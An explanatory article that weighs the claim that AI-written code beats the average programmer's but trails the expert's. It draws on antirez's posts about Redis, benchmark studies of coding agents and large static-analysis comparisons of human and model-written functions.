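# Is AI-generated code better than the average programmer's and worse than the expert's?

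## The claim and the four comparisons inside it

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Much of that training text is source code, so a model can turn a request in plain English into a working program. Programmers have used these models in their daily work since the early 2020s, and many have come to a similar opinion. They say a model now writes routine code better than the average programmer does, across more languages and tools than any one person knows, but still does worse than specialists in narrow, demanding domains. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, holds a version of this view. He thinks the output falls short of the best hand-written software but mostly surpasses decent hand-written code.

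The opinion is plausible, but its terms are vague. "Routine" here means script-level code: short, self-contained programs whose requirements fit in a paragraph and whose methods are widely known, such as a script that renames a folder of photographs by date. Expert depth means skill that takes years to acquire and that most programmers lack, in a narrow domain such as databases or compilers (programs that translate source code into processor instructions). A specialist is someone with long experience in either such a domain or a particular codebase, meaning all the source code behind a product.

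"Average programmer" is the most ambiguous term in the claim. Researchers have compared models with students, working professionals, and whoever wrote the public code they downloaded. In 2022, people likened DeepMind's AlphaCode to an average human programmer, but the comparison was with people who had entered programming contests, which most programmers never do. A model could beat one of these groups and lose to another, so researchers have to specify which group they mean.

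### Agents, tests and benchmarks

Early coding assistants returned text and stopped. An agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it determines that the task is done. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) used a typical setup. Each agent fetched a problem, wrote a program to a file, ran it, read the error messages and revised it as many times as needed. It could then submit the program up to three times to hidden tests, which returned only the number of checks passed.

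Programmers call such a set of automatic checks a test suite. Each check gives the program some input and compares the result with the right answer. A simple one for Redis, in an example from antirez, stores the number 10 under the name "foo" and reads it back. Checking that replication works, meaning that a second machine keeps a faithful copy of the data, is much harder. A suite can also run every line of a program without putting it into every state it can reach, so passing shows only that the program behaves correctly in the cases tested.

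That is one reason teams also read each other's code. On a shared codebase, a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and colleagues comment on it before they merge or reject it. A reviewer may reject code that passes every test, for instance because it duplicates something already in the codebase.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models. Usually each task has a written description and a test suite, and the score is the share of tasks where the model's program passes every test. Some benchmarks take their tasks from real projects and use the reference patch, the change a human developer made, as the standard. When the task is to make a program faster, researchers can calculate a speedup ratio by dividing the speed gain from the model's change by the gain from the expert's. A ratio of 1 means the model matched the expert. If the expert made the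 program four times as fast and the model made it twice as fast, the ratio is 0.5.

### Two comparisons, four cells

The claim sounds like one statement about how good models are. It joins two, and they differ in both the task and the human.

| | Average programmer | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| **Script-level code** | The model is better | No prediction |
| **Narrow, demanding domain** | No prediction | The model is worse |

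The two filled cells differ in both the task and the human, so evidence for both would still not show which difference matters. If models do worse than database specialists, they may write poor database code, or they may write good database code and the specialists write even better. Evidence for the empty cells would distinguish these explanations.

One gap is how a model compares with a specialist on script-level code. A compiler engineer who needs a quick script to tidy a spreadsheet may carry good habits over from compilers, or may be clumsy with spreadsheets. This matters because specialists also write plenty of routine code, and they should hand it over if a model does it better. The other gap is how a model compares with the average programmer in a narrow domain, where a specialist often isn't available. A small firm with a slow database asks whoever is on staff, and a model may do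 better than that person but still not well enough.

Writers disagree about how high a bar the average programmer sets. In *We're all bad at writing software*, Senko Rašić (2026) puts it very low. He trusts neither models nor people, and calls people, himself included, "exceptionally bad at writing software". His evidence is the tools programmers have built to protect themselves from their own mistakes, from coloured text that makes code easier to read to languages that refuse to run certain kinds of faulty program. He attributes good software to diligent practice, especially exhaustive testing and debugging, and hardly at all to brilliance. He thinks both models and people can produce garbage or good code, depending on how well they are guided and constrained.

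Rašić presents no measurements, and the existence of safety tools shows that errors are common but not how common. Still, his argument also applies to specialists. If careful procedure explains most of what good programmers achieve, it also explains part of the specialist's advantage, and an agent can follow such procedure too, for example by running tests for hours.

### The arithmetic of breadth

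The case for the model on routine code rests largely on breadth. Suppose, using invented numbers, that programming divides into 20 areas of equal weight. One person is better than 95% of programmers in one area and better than 40% in each of the other 19, so that person's average standing is (95 + 19 × 40) / 20, or about 43. A model that is better than 75% of programmers in every area averages 75, and it outperforms the person in all but one area.

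This comparison depends heavily on the equal weights. People do not spread their time evenly over 20 areas, because they get hired for the one they are good at. Someone who spends a share *w* of the week in the strong area has an average standing of 95*w* + 40(1 − *w*), which exceeds 75 when *w* is above 35/55, about 64%. So the same person has a higher average than the model when working full-time in that area, but a lower one when working across all 20. Breadth is most useful to people who often work with unfamiliar tools, and antirez was already complaining in January 2024 about the hours it takes to learn some overly complicated interface.

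A second weakness is that percentiles rank programmers without showing how much better one is than another. Programmers at the 75th and 95th percentiles may write photo-renaming scripts that no user could tell apart, but in a database the same gap may decide whether customers' records survive a power cut. The ranking also depends on who is in it. Most programmers have never written a database engine, so a model could outrank three quarters of them at it and still write a bad one.

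Mathematicians have had the same discussion. In a spring 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Terence Tao said that AI tools "excel at breadth, and humans excel at depth," adding that he meant human experts. In his view, the tools of the time applied standard techniques well but got stuck on problems that needed a new one. He thought the next big advance in the models might bring a few more problems within their reach.

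### Why depth might be weak

Justin Skycak's *An LLM is like a Well-Read, Skilled Junior* gives the specialist's side. He writes that a model can help to compile ideas at the start of a project and can build something once a person has specified it completely, but that at a senior enough level 99% of the work lies between those two points. A junior left alone with that work may be satisfied with something that runs but does not solve the problem. The essay is undated and rests on his own experience, so it may describe older models. The comparison to a well-read junior is common, though. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones, in a remark reposted by Willison (2025), likens a model to a junior developer who has read every textbook but has no practical experience with your codebase.

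Why should a well-read junior stay a junior? People offer several explanations, all of them still hypotheses.

Models have little public code to train on in narrow domains. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on 227 hard problems translated into nine programming languages, with one attempt at each. The models solved 59–89% in Python and Java, which each have around 20 million public repositories (shared project folders). They solved 27–84% in five less common languages, such as R and Haskell, and 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit, which are too new for the models to have seen much code in them. Further training on the little code available raised the score in these two languages to about 15%, and a refinement of that method raised it above 25%.

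These models worked without tools, however, and tools make a large difference. Sharma and colleagues tested agents on four deliberately strange languages from *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a benchmark whose languages have between 340 and more than 60,000 times fewer public repositories than Python. GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, solved 99.7% of the problems, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and the weakest agent, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3%. In the hardest languages, the strong agents mostly wrote Python programs that generated the code instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this in the language Brainfuck, Opus went from solving 64 of 80 problems to solving 27, and GPT-5.4 went from 79 to 29.

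So scarce training data is a handicap, but a good agent can often get around it. However, the problems were short exercises, like sorting a list of numbers. They were routine work in an unfamiliar language, so they did not test expert depth.

Another explanation is that the knowledge was never written down. *Depth Over Breadth* (2026), an essay by a computer scientist at Northeastern University, gives the example of invoices. A general model can read the vendor, date and total from the page, but the account the company should charge is almost never there, because the vendor does not know the customer's books. Programmers describe the same difficulty in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026). One of them has to ask a colleague why a piece of code looks the way it does, "but the model has no way to ask."

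Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, tried to measure the effect. An agent running the model DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of the tasks in a benchmark of domain-specific code. When the researchers gave it the source code of every component that a correct solution depends on, the score rose by a fifth, to roughly 23%. Summaries of how those components work, which the agent wrote after exploring the codebase, raised the score by only 4.8% in relative terms.

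In one failed task, the agent had to set up a search engine that finds passages relevant to a user's question. The project wraps every question in a fixed template before converting the text into numbers for comparison, so the stored passages need the same template to match well. No document in the codebase records this, and the agent's code left the template out. The code also didn't register its language model in a shared directory where other parts of the project look for one, so those parts would have switched to a default model without warning. The code ran without an error but passed none of the tests. The agent's log contains no sign that it had looked for either rule.

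This is good evidence that unwritten rules matter, though a brilliant but newly hired programmer would probably have failed in the same way. Unwritten rules explain why models lose to insiders, but they are a much weaker explanation for why models should lose to compiler experts in general, whose knowledge is in textbooks. The agent could also learn some of the rules. When Jiang and colleagues had it practise by rewriting existing functions and comparing the results with the originals, it did 16.7% better, in relative terms, than the best rival method.

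In *Verifiability* (November 2025), Andrej Karpathy gives a different account, based on how developers train models. Much of the training is practice, which requires a task that the model can restart, attempt many times efficiently, and have scored automatically. He wrote that models may surpass the best experts on such tasks, while they lag on tasks that need context and common sense.

If Karpathy is right, the claim is wrong to divide programming by the skill it takes, because models improve most where a computer can check the result. Speeding up a program is expert work, but a computer can time it, so models should become good at it. Keeping a modest program easy to read is ordinary work, but it has no automatic test, so models might stay mediocre at it.

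### Outward and inward quality

"Better" has two meanings for code. Outward quality is how well the program works when it runs, including whether its answers are correct, how fast it is and how well it resists attack. Inward quality is how well the source code is written, including whether it has readable names and a sensible structure. Inward quality matters mostly for maintainability, which is how easily someone else can understand, change and extend the code without breaking it. Researchers often estimate maintainability by static analysis, which measures the source code without running it.

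In *Why Even Write Code in a Professional Context?*, David Copeland (2026) doubts that code's internal quality is worth much to an employer. He calls AI code "probably fine (but certainly not great)" and can find no convincing reason to write code by hand at work, a conclusion he dislikes. He imagines the AI as a black box that takes in a system and a request and returns the system with the change made, and asks whether it matters what the code looks like if the result works. A team that thinks it does can add its standards to the request and have a static analyser send the code back until it complies.

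Copeland argues that even if AI-generated code is still worse than a person's, what a company builds affects its results far more than how anyone writes the code, and messy code can still make money. He adds that when programmers praise the quality of code, they usually mean that it looks familiar.

The analyser in his scheme can enforce only rules that someone has written down, and the search-engine task failed on rules that nobody had written down. His argument is strong for a script that runs once, but weaker for a codebase that people will extend for ten years, because bad structure eventually delays features and causes bugs that customers notice. Sanfilippo objects to the structure and needless complexity of AI code, so he and Copeland could agree on every fact about a program and still disagree about whether it is good enough.

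## One expert's verdict over time: the creator of Redis

Sanfilippo has published his opinion of AI-written code on the antirez blog since January 2024, and it has changed as he tried successive models on the same kind of work. He specializes in systems programming, which is writing software that other programs run on, such as databases and operating systems. Redis keeps its data in memory so that it can answer quickly, and he writes it in C, a language in which the programmer manages memory by hand.

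### January 2024: good at Python, poor at C

In the first post, antirez compares the models of the day to an erudite fool, who knows a great deal but reasons badly. He had GPT-4 write small Python programs that he would use a few times at most. One plotted the training progress of a neural network and took thirty seconds. Another read the booking records of his rental apartments, calculated the average nightly price for each month, and ran correctly on the first try.

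The results were much worse in C. He asked GPT-4 for a Bloom filter, a compact structure for checking whether an item might be in a collection. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an item, the program checks whether all of its bits are 1. Sometimes other items have set the same bits, which causes a false match. He asked for a filter that could hold 100,000 items with at most 5% false matches.

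GPT-4 sized the row correctly, at about 624,000 bits, and its formula gave four hash functions. But it wrote only two, with a comment suggesting that the user add more. With *n* items, *m* bits and *k* ideal hash functions, the rate of wrong matches is about (1 − e^(−*kn*/*m*))^*k*. This gives 5% for four functions and 7.5% for two, so the program missed its target.

His own complaint was about the design, because a good programmer would write one hash function that takes a number along with the item and gives a different position for each number. GPT-4 did not do this when he asked for the whole program, but it wrote a much more acceptable function when he asked for that function by itself. He concluded that in systems programming, models almost never gave an experienced programmer an acceptable solution. At that point, his experience fitted the popular claim well.

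### May 2025: the vector-set bug

His best-known example comes from vector sets, a Redis data type he designed. Each element of a vector set has a vector, a list of numbers that describes it, and users can ask for the elements most similar to a given one. A shop could store a vector for every product photo and find the products that look most like the one on a customer's screen.

Comparing the query with millions of vectors would be slow, so Redis links each element to a few similar ones. A search starts at some element, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the query, and stops when no neighbour is closer. Extra layers with fewer elements let the search cover long distances first. In antirez's early results with a single layer, searches still reached the right area but needed more computation.

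Redis saves these links to disk, because rebuilding them every time it starts would be about 100 times slower. The file refers to elements by number, and Redis turns each number into a pointer, the element's address in memory, when it loads the file.

Antirez's version requires every link to run both ways. In *Human coders are still better than LLMs* (May 2025), he describes what happens when a damaged file breaks that rule. Suppose the file lists a link from A to B but none from B to A. When a user deletes B, Redis goes through B's links and clears the matching link in each neighbour. A is not among them, so it keeps a pointer to memory that Redis has released. A later search that passes through A follows the pointer and reads whatever is there now. This fault, called a use-after-free, can crash a server or let an attacker break in.

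The obvious fix is to look for A among B's links whenever A links to B. He wrote this first, and a fuzzer, a program that feeds in randomly damaged data, could no longer trigger the bug. But loading 20 million vectors now took about 90 seconds instead of 45. If each vector has 32 links, there are 640 million links to check, and each check may read up to 32 entries elsewhere in memory.

He asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for something faster. It suggested keeping each list of links in sorted order, so that the program could find an entry by repeatedly halving the list. He doubted that this would help with lists of only 16 or 32 entries. Gemini had nothing better to offer, so he worked out an alternative in three steps:

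1. **A table.** The program turns each link into a record of the two addresses and the layer. It always puts the larger address first, so that A to B and B to A give the same record. It adds a record to the table on the first sighting and removes it on the second. If the table is not empty at the end, some link runs only one way. Redis already reads every link once to turn numbers into pointers, so this needs no extra pass.
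2. **A running total.** The operation XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, so applying the same number twice changes nothing. Starting from 0 and applying 5, 9, 5 and 9 gives 0, and leaving out the last 9 gives 9. One total can therefore replace the whole table.
3. **A secret.** Several one-way links can cancel by accident. For example, 3, 5 and 6 also give 0. Gemini pointed out that memory addresses resemble each other, which makes this likelier, and he added that attackers can often guess them. His remedy was to put a random secret number in front of each record, hash the result to 128 bits, and apply XOR to the hashes.

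With a good hash function, random damage would go undetected about once in 2^128 cases, and according to Gemini's analysis, an attacker would also find it very hard to evade the check. But the scheme as he describes it would miss a file that lists B twice among A's links when B has no link to A, because the two copies cancel whatever the secret is. The program would also have to look for repeats in each list, which he does not mention.

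Gemini's suggestion made each lookup faster. Sanfilippo's scheme removed the lookups and needed 16 bytes of extra memory. The episode shows the difference between locally good code, which carries out one step correctly and quickly, and good overall design, which means choosing the right steps and data layout for the program.

He concluded that human creativity still had an edge. One conversation is weak evidence for this, and Gemini couldn't run or time anything. He also published no loading time for the new scheme and had not finally decided to use it. An ordinary programmer might well have stopped at the sorted lists too, so the episode mainly shows how a model compared with a specialist. He credited Gemini with checking his ideas, and thought that having something to talk to may have led him to them.

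### July 2025 to May 2026: from chat window to agent

In July 2025 antirez still advised programmers to keep models under close control. He wrote that models left alone with a demanding goal produced fragile programs that were larger and more complex than necessary. He recommended against agents and told readers to copy code by hand between their terminal and a chat window, so that they would follow every step. He thought a person and a model did the best work together. Reviews by Gemini and Claude had immediately caught many of the bugs he had introduced into vector sets. On the forum Hacker News he added that a model couldn't code as well as a top human but could write a non-trivial program from start to finish without revising it.

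Six months later, in January 2026, antirez had dropped most of this advice. He wrote that for most projects it no longer made sense to write the code yourself, except for fun, and that models were particularly well suited to systems programming. He had finished four jobs in hours instead of weeks by prompting, mostly with Anthropic's agent Claude Code. In one, the agent took five minutes to write a 700-line C library that runs a small text-analysis model only 15% slower than the widely used PyTorch does. In another, it took about 20 minutes to reproduce his recent changes to Redis's internals. The agent had his design document for that job, so the result shows how fast it could carry out a good design, but not whether it would have come up with one.

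Redis Arrays was a longer test. An array stores values at numbered positions, and the numbers may be far apart. antirez spent the first month on a specification, which he began by hand and refined in discussion with Claude Opus and GPT-5.3. Models then wrote the code while he reviewed it.

The worst mistake he reports was his own. He wanted users to be able to store a single value at a position like 293,842,948,324 without using much memory, but his design used a directory that pointed to blocks of 4,096 positions. A directory reaching that far has about 72 million entries, or more than 570 MB at eight bytes each. He added another level above the directory, and credits AI with letting him take on complexity that he would otherwise have skipped.

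Then he read all the code line by line. It worked and had a very large test suite, but he found many small inefficiencies and design errors. He rewrote many modules, partly by hand. The project took four months, about as long as he would have expected without AI, though he got more done. In a Hacker News discussion he counted 4,075 lines in the two main files, or about 33 a day. One commenter there argued that reading so much code carefully can take longer than writing it.

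Redis released arrays in version 8.8. The July 2026 release notes from Redis (2026) list fixes to two vector-set commands but none to array commands. A later entry in Releasebot's *Redis Open Source Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix to an array command that could omit values after a gap. These are too few fixes to rank the vector-set code against the array code, especially as people may use one far more than the other.

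### June and July 2026: better than decent, weaker on design

In a June 2026 post, antirez wrote that AI code falls short of the best hand-written software but mostly beats decent code. He thinks it falls short in structure and in "economy of complexity", which means using no more machinery than the problem needs. He describes the comparison with decent code as a feeling, and limits it to cases where someone manages the process well. "Decent" is probably a higher bar than "average", since he also thinks poorly of most software from before AI. He ranks code by quality, whereas the popular claim divides programming into routine work and narrow domains.

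He accepts some loss of quality for speed, and hopes that better testing will make up for part of the loss. His example is DwarfStar, his program for running language models on a personal computer. Before a release, an agent reads the latest changes, works out what they might have broken, and runs a list of checks that people used to do by hand or skip. One check is that two laptops running a model together still produce coherent text.

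In *Control the ideas, not the code* (July 2026), antirez writes that models are "very good at writing locally optimal code" but worse, though improving, with big ideas. The Bloom filter and the vector sets fit this description well. He therefore advises experts to stop reading most AI code, and instead to ask the model how each part works, judge whether the design is right, and use the time saved for testing. He still checks all AI code for Redis, out of respect for users who edit it by hand, but thinks the checking is mostly pointless.

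He gives two reasons that concern quality. He dislikes some of the AI code he reads, but finds "far worse" code in files by other Redis contributors. He adds that those contributors are good coders and that the difference is a matter of taste. He also predicts that reviews by two recent models, Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, would find many more errors in his latest project than his own review would, but he gives no error counts.

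That project aimed to halve the memory that Redis needs for sorted sets, which keep their members in order of a score, as a leaderboard does. Valentine and Andriciuc (2026), in *From Skiplists to B+ Trees*, report that the older structure in Valkey, a rival database, used about 37 bytes per member on top of the member's own text. They replaced it with a B+ tree, which packs many members into each block of memory, and cut the overhead by 36–43%. Redis 8.12 shipped a B+ tree for large sorted sets in November 2026, according to Releasebot, whose notes do not name the programmer. A late test version had fixed a bug that could store a member twice. If the code is his, both his review and the models' missed that bug.

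DwarfStar is his strongest evidence that models can do well in a demanding domain. AI wrote all of its code for running two recent language models, and when he compared it with other people's programs, theirs sometimes had more errors. He warns that asking for such a program isn't enough, because someone has to understand the domain and choose the design.

Later that month antirez compared the expert's new role to that of Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development. Torvalds rarely reads each change line by line. He decides the direction and relies on maintainers, each responsible for one part, and in antirez's comparison agents take the maintainers' place. Maganti, in *AI agents are not subsystem maintainers*, objects that Torvalds can work this way because his maintainers have earned his trust by repeatedly showing good judgement, which current models have not done. The objection is serious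 because a maintainer has to make design decisions about a whole part of the system, and antirez himself finds models weaker at big ideas.

### How far to trust one judge

Sanfilippo knows his field, used the models on software that people depend on, and loves writing code by hand, so he had some reason to resist his conclusion. But he also has a financial interest in it, because he works for Redis and disclosed on the Redis blog that he holds stock options. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion called his enthusiasm an advertisement for the company's AI products. However, he already had the options in May 2025, when he wrote that AI was far behind human intelligence, so they do not explain why he changed his mind.

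The way he compares code is a bigger problem. He chose the tasks and knew which code came from a model, which graders in a blinded study would not know. He also guided the models throughout, and he says results differ vastly depending on who guides them. His posts therefore show what an expert can do with a model, and an average programmer using the same model might do much worse.

With those limits, he supports two parts of the claim, that models write routine code well and that the best human work is still better. He no longer thinks models are weak in C and systems programming, his main complaint in 2024, but he still thinks they are weak at design. He has never compared models directly with average programmers, and the contributors whose files he criticises are database specialists. He has not blogged about programming since July 2026, so he has not yet said whether later models have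 improved at design.

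## Short programs compared by static analysis

Sanfilippo judged a handful of programs, and he knew who or what had written each one. Static analysis avoids both problems, because researchers can run one tool with the same rules over hundreds of thousands of programs. But a tool detects only what somebody has turned into a rule or formula, and the best-known formulas depend heavily on program length.

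### Three formulas and a leap year

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. In ordinary code it is one more than the number of decisions (each "if", each loop, each "and" or "or" in a condition), so a function with no decisions has a complexity of 1.

Halstead volume measures how much code a reader has to take in. The tool splits the code into tokens, which are its names, numbers, keywords and symbols. If there are *N* tokens in total and *η* different ones, the volume is

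V = N × log₂ η

The maintainability index combines the volume V, the complexity C and the number of lines L:

index = (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L) × 100 / 171

The maintainability index starts at 171 and subtracts penalties for code size and branching. Negative results count as 0, and a higher index is supposed to mean that the code is easier to maintain.

A small example shows how this works. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that a century year must also divide by 400. Both of these Python functions are correct (the % sign gives the remainder of a division):

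```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

```
def is_leap(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The table adds two variants. One is the longer function with each "return" moved onto the same line as its "if". The other checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, so it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year.

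| Version | Lines | Complexity | Tokens (different) | Volume | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expression | 2 | 3 | 26 (16) | 104 | 78.9 |
| Step by step | 6 | 3 | 30 (16) | 120 | 68.1 |
| Step by step, fewer line breaks | 4 | 3 | 30 (16) | 120 | 71.9 |
| Wrong: divides by 4 only | 2 | 1 | 12 (11) | 42 | 82.0 |

The two correct functions make the same number of decisions, and many people would find the longer one easier to follow. Yet the longer one's index is 11 points lower, almost entirely because of its four extra lines. Deleting two line breaks recovers 4 points. The wrong function, which leaves out a necessary check, has the highest index of all.

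### Half a million functions from GitHub

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, collected 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from nearly 17,000 public GitHub projects. Each function had a docstring, a short description by its author. The researchers gave three models the docstring and the function's first line, which lists its name and inputs, and asked them to write the rest. The models were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and the April 2023 version of ChatGPT, all far behind the models of late 2026.

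They then ran Pylint on the Python code and PMD on the Java code. These tools check code against hundreds of rules and issue a warning for each violation. To compare the two languages, two researchers independently sorted the rules into six types of defect, such as faulty assignment of values, flawed logic and missing checks, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team checked security with Semgrep, which searches for risky patterns and labels each with its entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses.

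Nobody ran the functions. A "defect" here is a warning from a static analysis tool, and some functions without warnings may not work.

The models' code was shorter and simpler. Human functions averaged about 13 lines and had a complexity of 3.5 to 4, while the models' functions averaged 4 to 8 lines and had a complexity of roughly 2. The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning.

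| Author | Python, defects | Python, security | Java, defects | Java, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 55.5% | 5.6% | 34.3% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT | 38.7% | 8.0% | 35.3% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61.0% | 8.0% | 69.9% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.5% | 5.7% | 27.2% | 6.1% |

On defects, ChatGPT did best in Python and Qwen did best in Java, while DeepSeek did worse than people in both. On security, people did best in both languages, though Qwen did almost as well in Python.

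The kinds of warning also differed. Nearly half of the human Python warnings came from one rule, which flags code that uses a part of another object marked as internal. Programmers often do this on purpose within their own project. A model given one docstring and no project has few such parts to use, so the rule partly measures how much of the project the programmer or model could see. The models' most common fault in Python was a function input that is never used, which occurred 32,992 times in ChatGPT's code and 213,264 times in Qwen's. This is also consistent with the models having to accept a given list of inputs without knowing what they were all for.

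Code length also distorts the defect counts. ChatGPT's Python code triggered fewer warnings in total than the human code, 185,110 compared with 429,247. But when the rule about internal parts is excluded, ChatGPT's code has more warnings per 1,000 lines, about 91 compared with about 63.

The count per function is fairer if the model's shorter code does the whole job. If the code is shorter because it leaves out part of the job, the count per line is fairer, though testing whether the code works would be better still.

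### What remains after controlling for length

The same team extended the study a year later in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026). They added 280,518 C functions, for a total of 787,562, and more ways of measuring them. For C, they replaced ChatGPT with gpt-oss-20B, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download.

The models' code scored higher than people's on the maintainability index, by 7.9 points in Python, 6.9 in Java and 10.2 in C. The two leap-year functions differ by more than that on the index, although both are correct and contain the same decisions. The researchers warn against reading the result as a win for the models, since shorter functions automatically score higher.

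In the human Java code, more complex functions tended to have more defect warnings, but most of this relationship disappeared after controlling for length. The correlation between cyclomatic complexity and the number of defect warnings fell from 0.49 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For Halstead volume it fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and for the maintainability index it went from −0.51 to −0.01. Security warnings had little correlation with any of these measures after controlling for length. A few correlations remained, but they were specific to one model or one rule.

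A longer function has more places where something can trigger a static analysis rule. Length therefore explains most of the apparent link between complexity and defects, and AI code seems simpler mostly because it is shorter.

Improta and colleagues think the models' code is shorter because it omits error handling, input checks and code for unusual cases. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The human functions had an advantage, because people may have revised them for years as users reported problems, while the models wrote each function once from a description of about 25 to 40 tokens.

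The team also made a comparison that did not depend on these formulas. They replaced all names and values with placeholders, then trained simple statistical models to guess each token from the few before it. Human Python code was the hardest to guess, at about 0.95 bits of surprise per token, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for code from the three AI models. The order was similar in Java and C. So the AI models reuse a narrower set of patterns. This need not be a fault, because predictable code can be easier to read and, as Copeland points out, programmers tend to praise familiar code.

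Results from the newest model in the study suggest that some of these differences are limited to older models. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 600 tasks on which at least two of the older models had triggered several warnings. Its functions were 99% as long as the human ones in Python, 95% in Java and 79% in C. They triggered 933 defect warnings, against 947 for the human versions. A similar count is a good result for Claude, since the team chose these tasks because other models had made mistakes on them.

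### Security depends on the language

In Python, the older models often wrote code open to command injection, in which an attacker puts commands into user input that the program passes to the operating system. Semgrep flagged this 13,419 times in ChatGPT's code and 2,243 times in the human code. In Java, DeepSeek's functions wrote sensitive data into log files 30,031 times, compared with 3,736 times in the human code.

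The results for C were different. Half of the security warnings in the human code were for buffer overflows, in which a program may write past the end of the memory set aside for some data. Code from all three models triggered fewer of these, and fewer warnings that Semgrep rates as severe. But the models also wrote much less code, so the last column of the table divides the number of severe warnings by the approximate number of lines.

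| Author of the C code | Average lines | Severe warnings | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 26.4 | 13,565 | 1.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14.5 | 5,941 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 12.5 | 6,580 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 7.1 | 11,491 | 5.8 |

Per line of code, Semgrep flagged slightly fewer problems in gpt-oss's programs than in people's, about as many in Qwen's and far more in DeepSeek's. Qwen's count is too low because 16% of its C answers were empty or malformed, and Semgrep cannot flag problems in code it cannot read.

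Claude Opus 4.8 still trailed human programmers on security. Semgrep flagged 30.2% of its 600 functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The gap was clear in Python, at 28.0% against 15.5%, and weaker or uncertain in C and Java. Severe warnings were more common in Claude's code than in human code only in Python, at 7.5% of functions against 1.5%. The choice of tasks probably exaggerates this gap, and Claude was not asked to write secure code.

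Counts of warnings are better at showing that two authors code differently than at showing how many exploitable vulnerabilities their programs contain. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies that also reports new experiments, cites work in which two scanners checked the same AI-generated code. One flagged 28–46% of the programs and the other 9–17%. The scanner with the lower figures, CodeQL, found only 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in a separate test on Java programs.

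Real attacks give firmer evidence. Kadam reports that in one benchmark, testers broke into about half of the working server programs written by AI. In another, 57% of an agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were also secure. These benchmarks show that models often write insecure code, but they don't show that people would do better, because they didn't test people. A user study in the same review comes closer to a comparison. Participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure.

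Copeland proposes having a static analyser send code back until it complies. In Kadam's experiments, this cut the number of warnings more than generating several versions and picking the best. But another model, acting as judge, rated the resulting code lower, and on one benchmark the share of working programs fell by up to 10 percentage points. Such judges agree poorly with human readers, and the drop in working programs did not appear on newer contest problems. Still, the method clearly improved only the warning count, which it was optimising. Kadam also cites systems that scored high on the maintainability index and then failed when the requirements changed.

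### Harder problems

The popular claim implies that models should lose their lead as problems get harder. Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, tested this on a collection of 10,000 Python problems at three levels: introductory, job interview and competition. They compared GPT-4o's solutions with human ones from contest and practice sites such as Codeforces and Codewars. The tool SonarQube flagged bugs and code smells, which are signs of poor structure, and estimated how long each would take to fix.

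When GPT-4o received only the problem, its code took an average of 3.8 minutes to repair at the introductory level, 5.5 at the interview level and 6.1 at the competition level. Human code averaged close to 7 minutes at every level, so the model's advantage shrank from about three and a half minutes to less than one. When the prompt also contained human solutions, the model's code took slightly longer to repair than the human code at the competition level.

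Code smells followed a less consistent pattern. The paper describes its figures as rates, but they add up to 100% across the human code and three versions of the model, so they are shares of a common total. GPT-4o without examples produced 51% of the smells on introductory problems, and people produced 22%. On competition problems the model produced 32% and people 40%, but the model had more of the smells that SonarQube rates critical. A critical smell can be minor, though. One human solution received that rating for loading a library it never used.

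The more serious problem is that many of the model's programs did not work, and this comparison counts a neat program as good code even if it gives the wrong answer. The researchers ran 15 sampled answers from each version. GPT-4o passed 8 when it was given no examples and 13 when it was given some. A version trained further on 240 human solutions had hardly any severe warnings except on competition problems, but only 7 of its 15 answers passed. All the human solutions worked.

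Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Beyond Functional Correctness* by analysing the working programs separately. They ran Pylint, SonarQube and Radon on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems. They had no human solutions, so their study shows how models differ from one another and how results change as problems get harder.

OpenAI's o3 used 12 lines of code per program on the easy problems it solved and 36 on the hard ones. Its Pylint warnings rose from 6.4 to 9.7 per program but fell from 52 to 27 per 100 lines. Several other models showed the same pattern. Part of the fall occurs because some warnings, such as the one for a file with no description at the top, can appear only once per program. Dividing by length therefore makes long programs look cleaner, while counting per program favours short ones.

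The maintainability index is also misleading here because Radon's version can add as many as 29 points for comments in the code. On the hard problems they solved, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs of similar length (42 and 39 lines), but their indexes were 40.7 and 66.7. Most of that difference comes from comments, since Gemini's programs had 17 lines of them on average and DeepSeek's had almost none.

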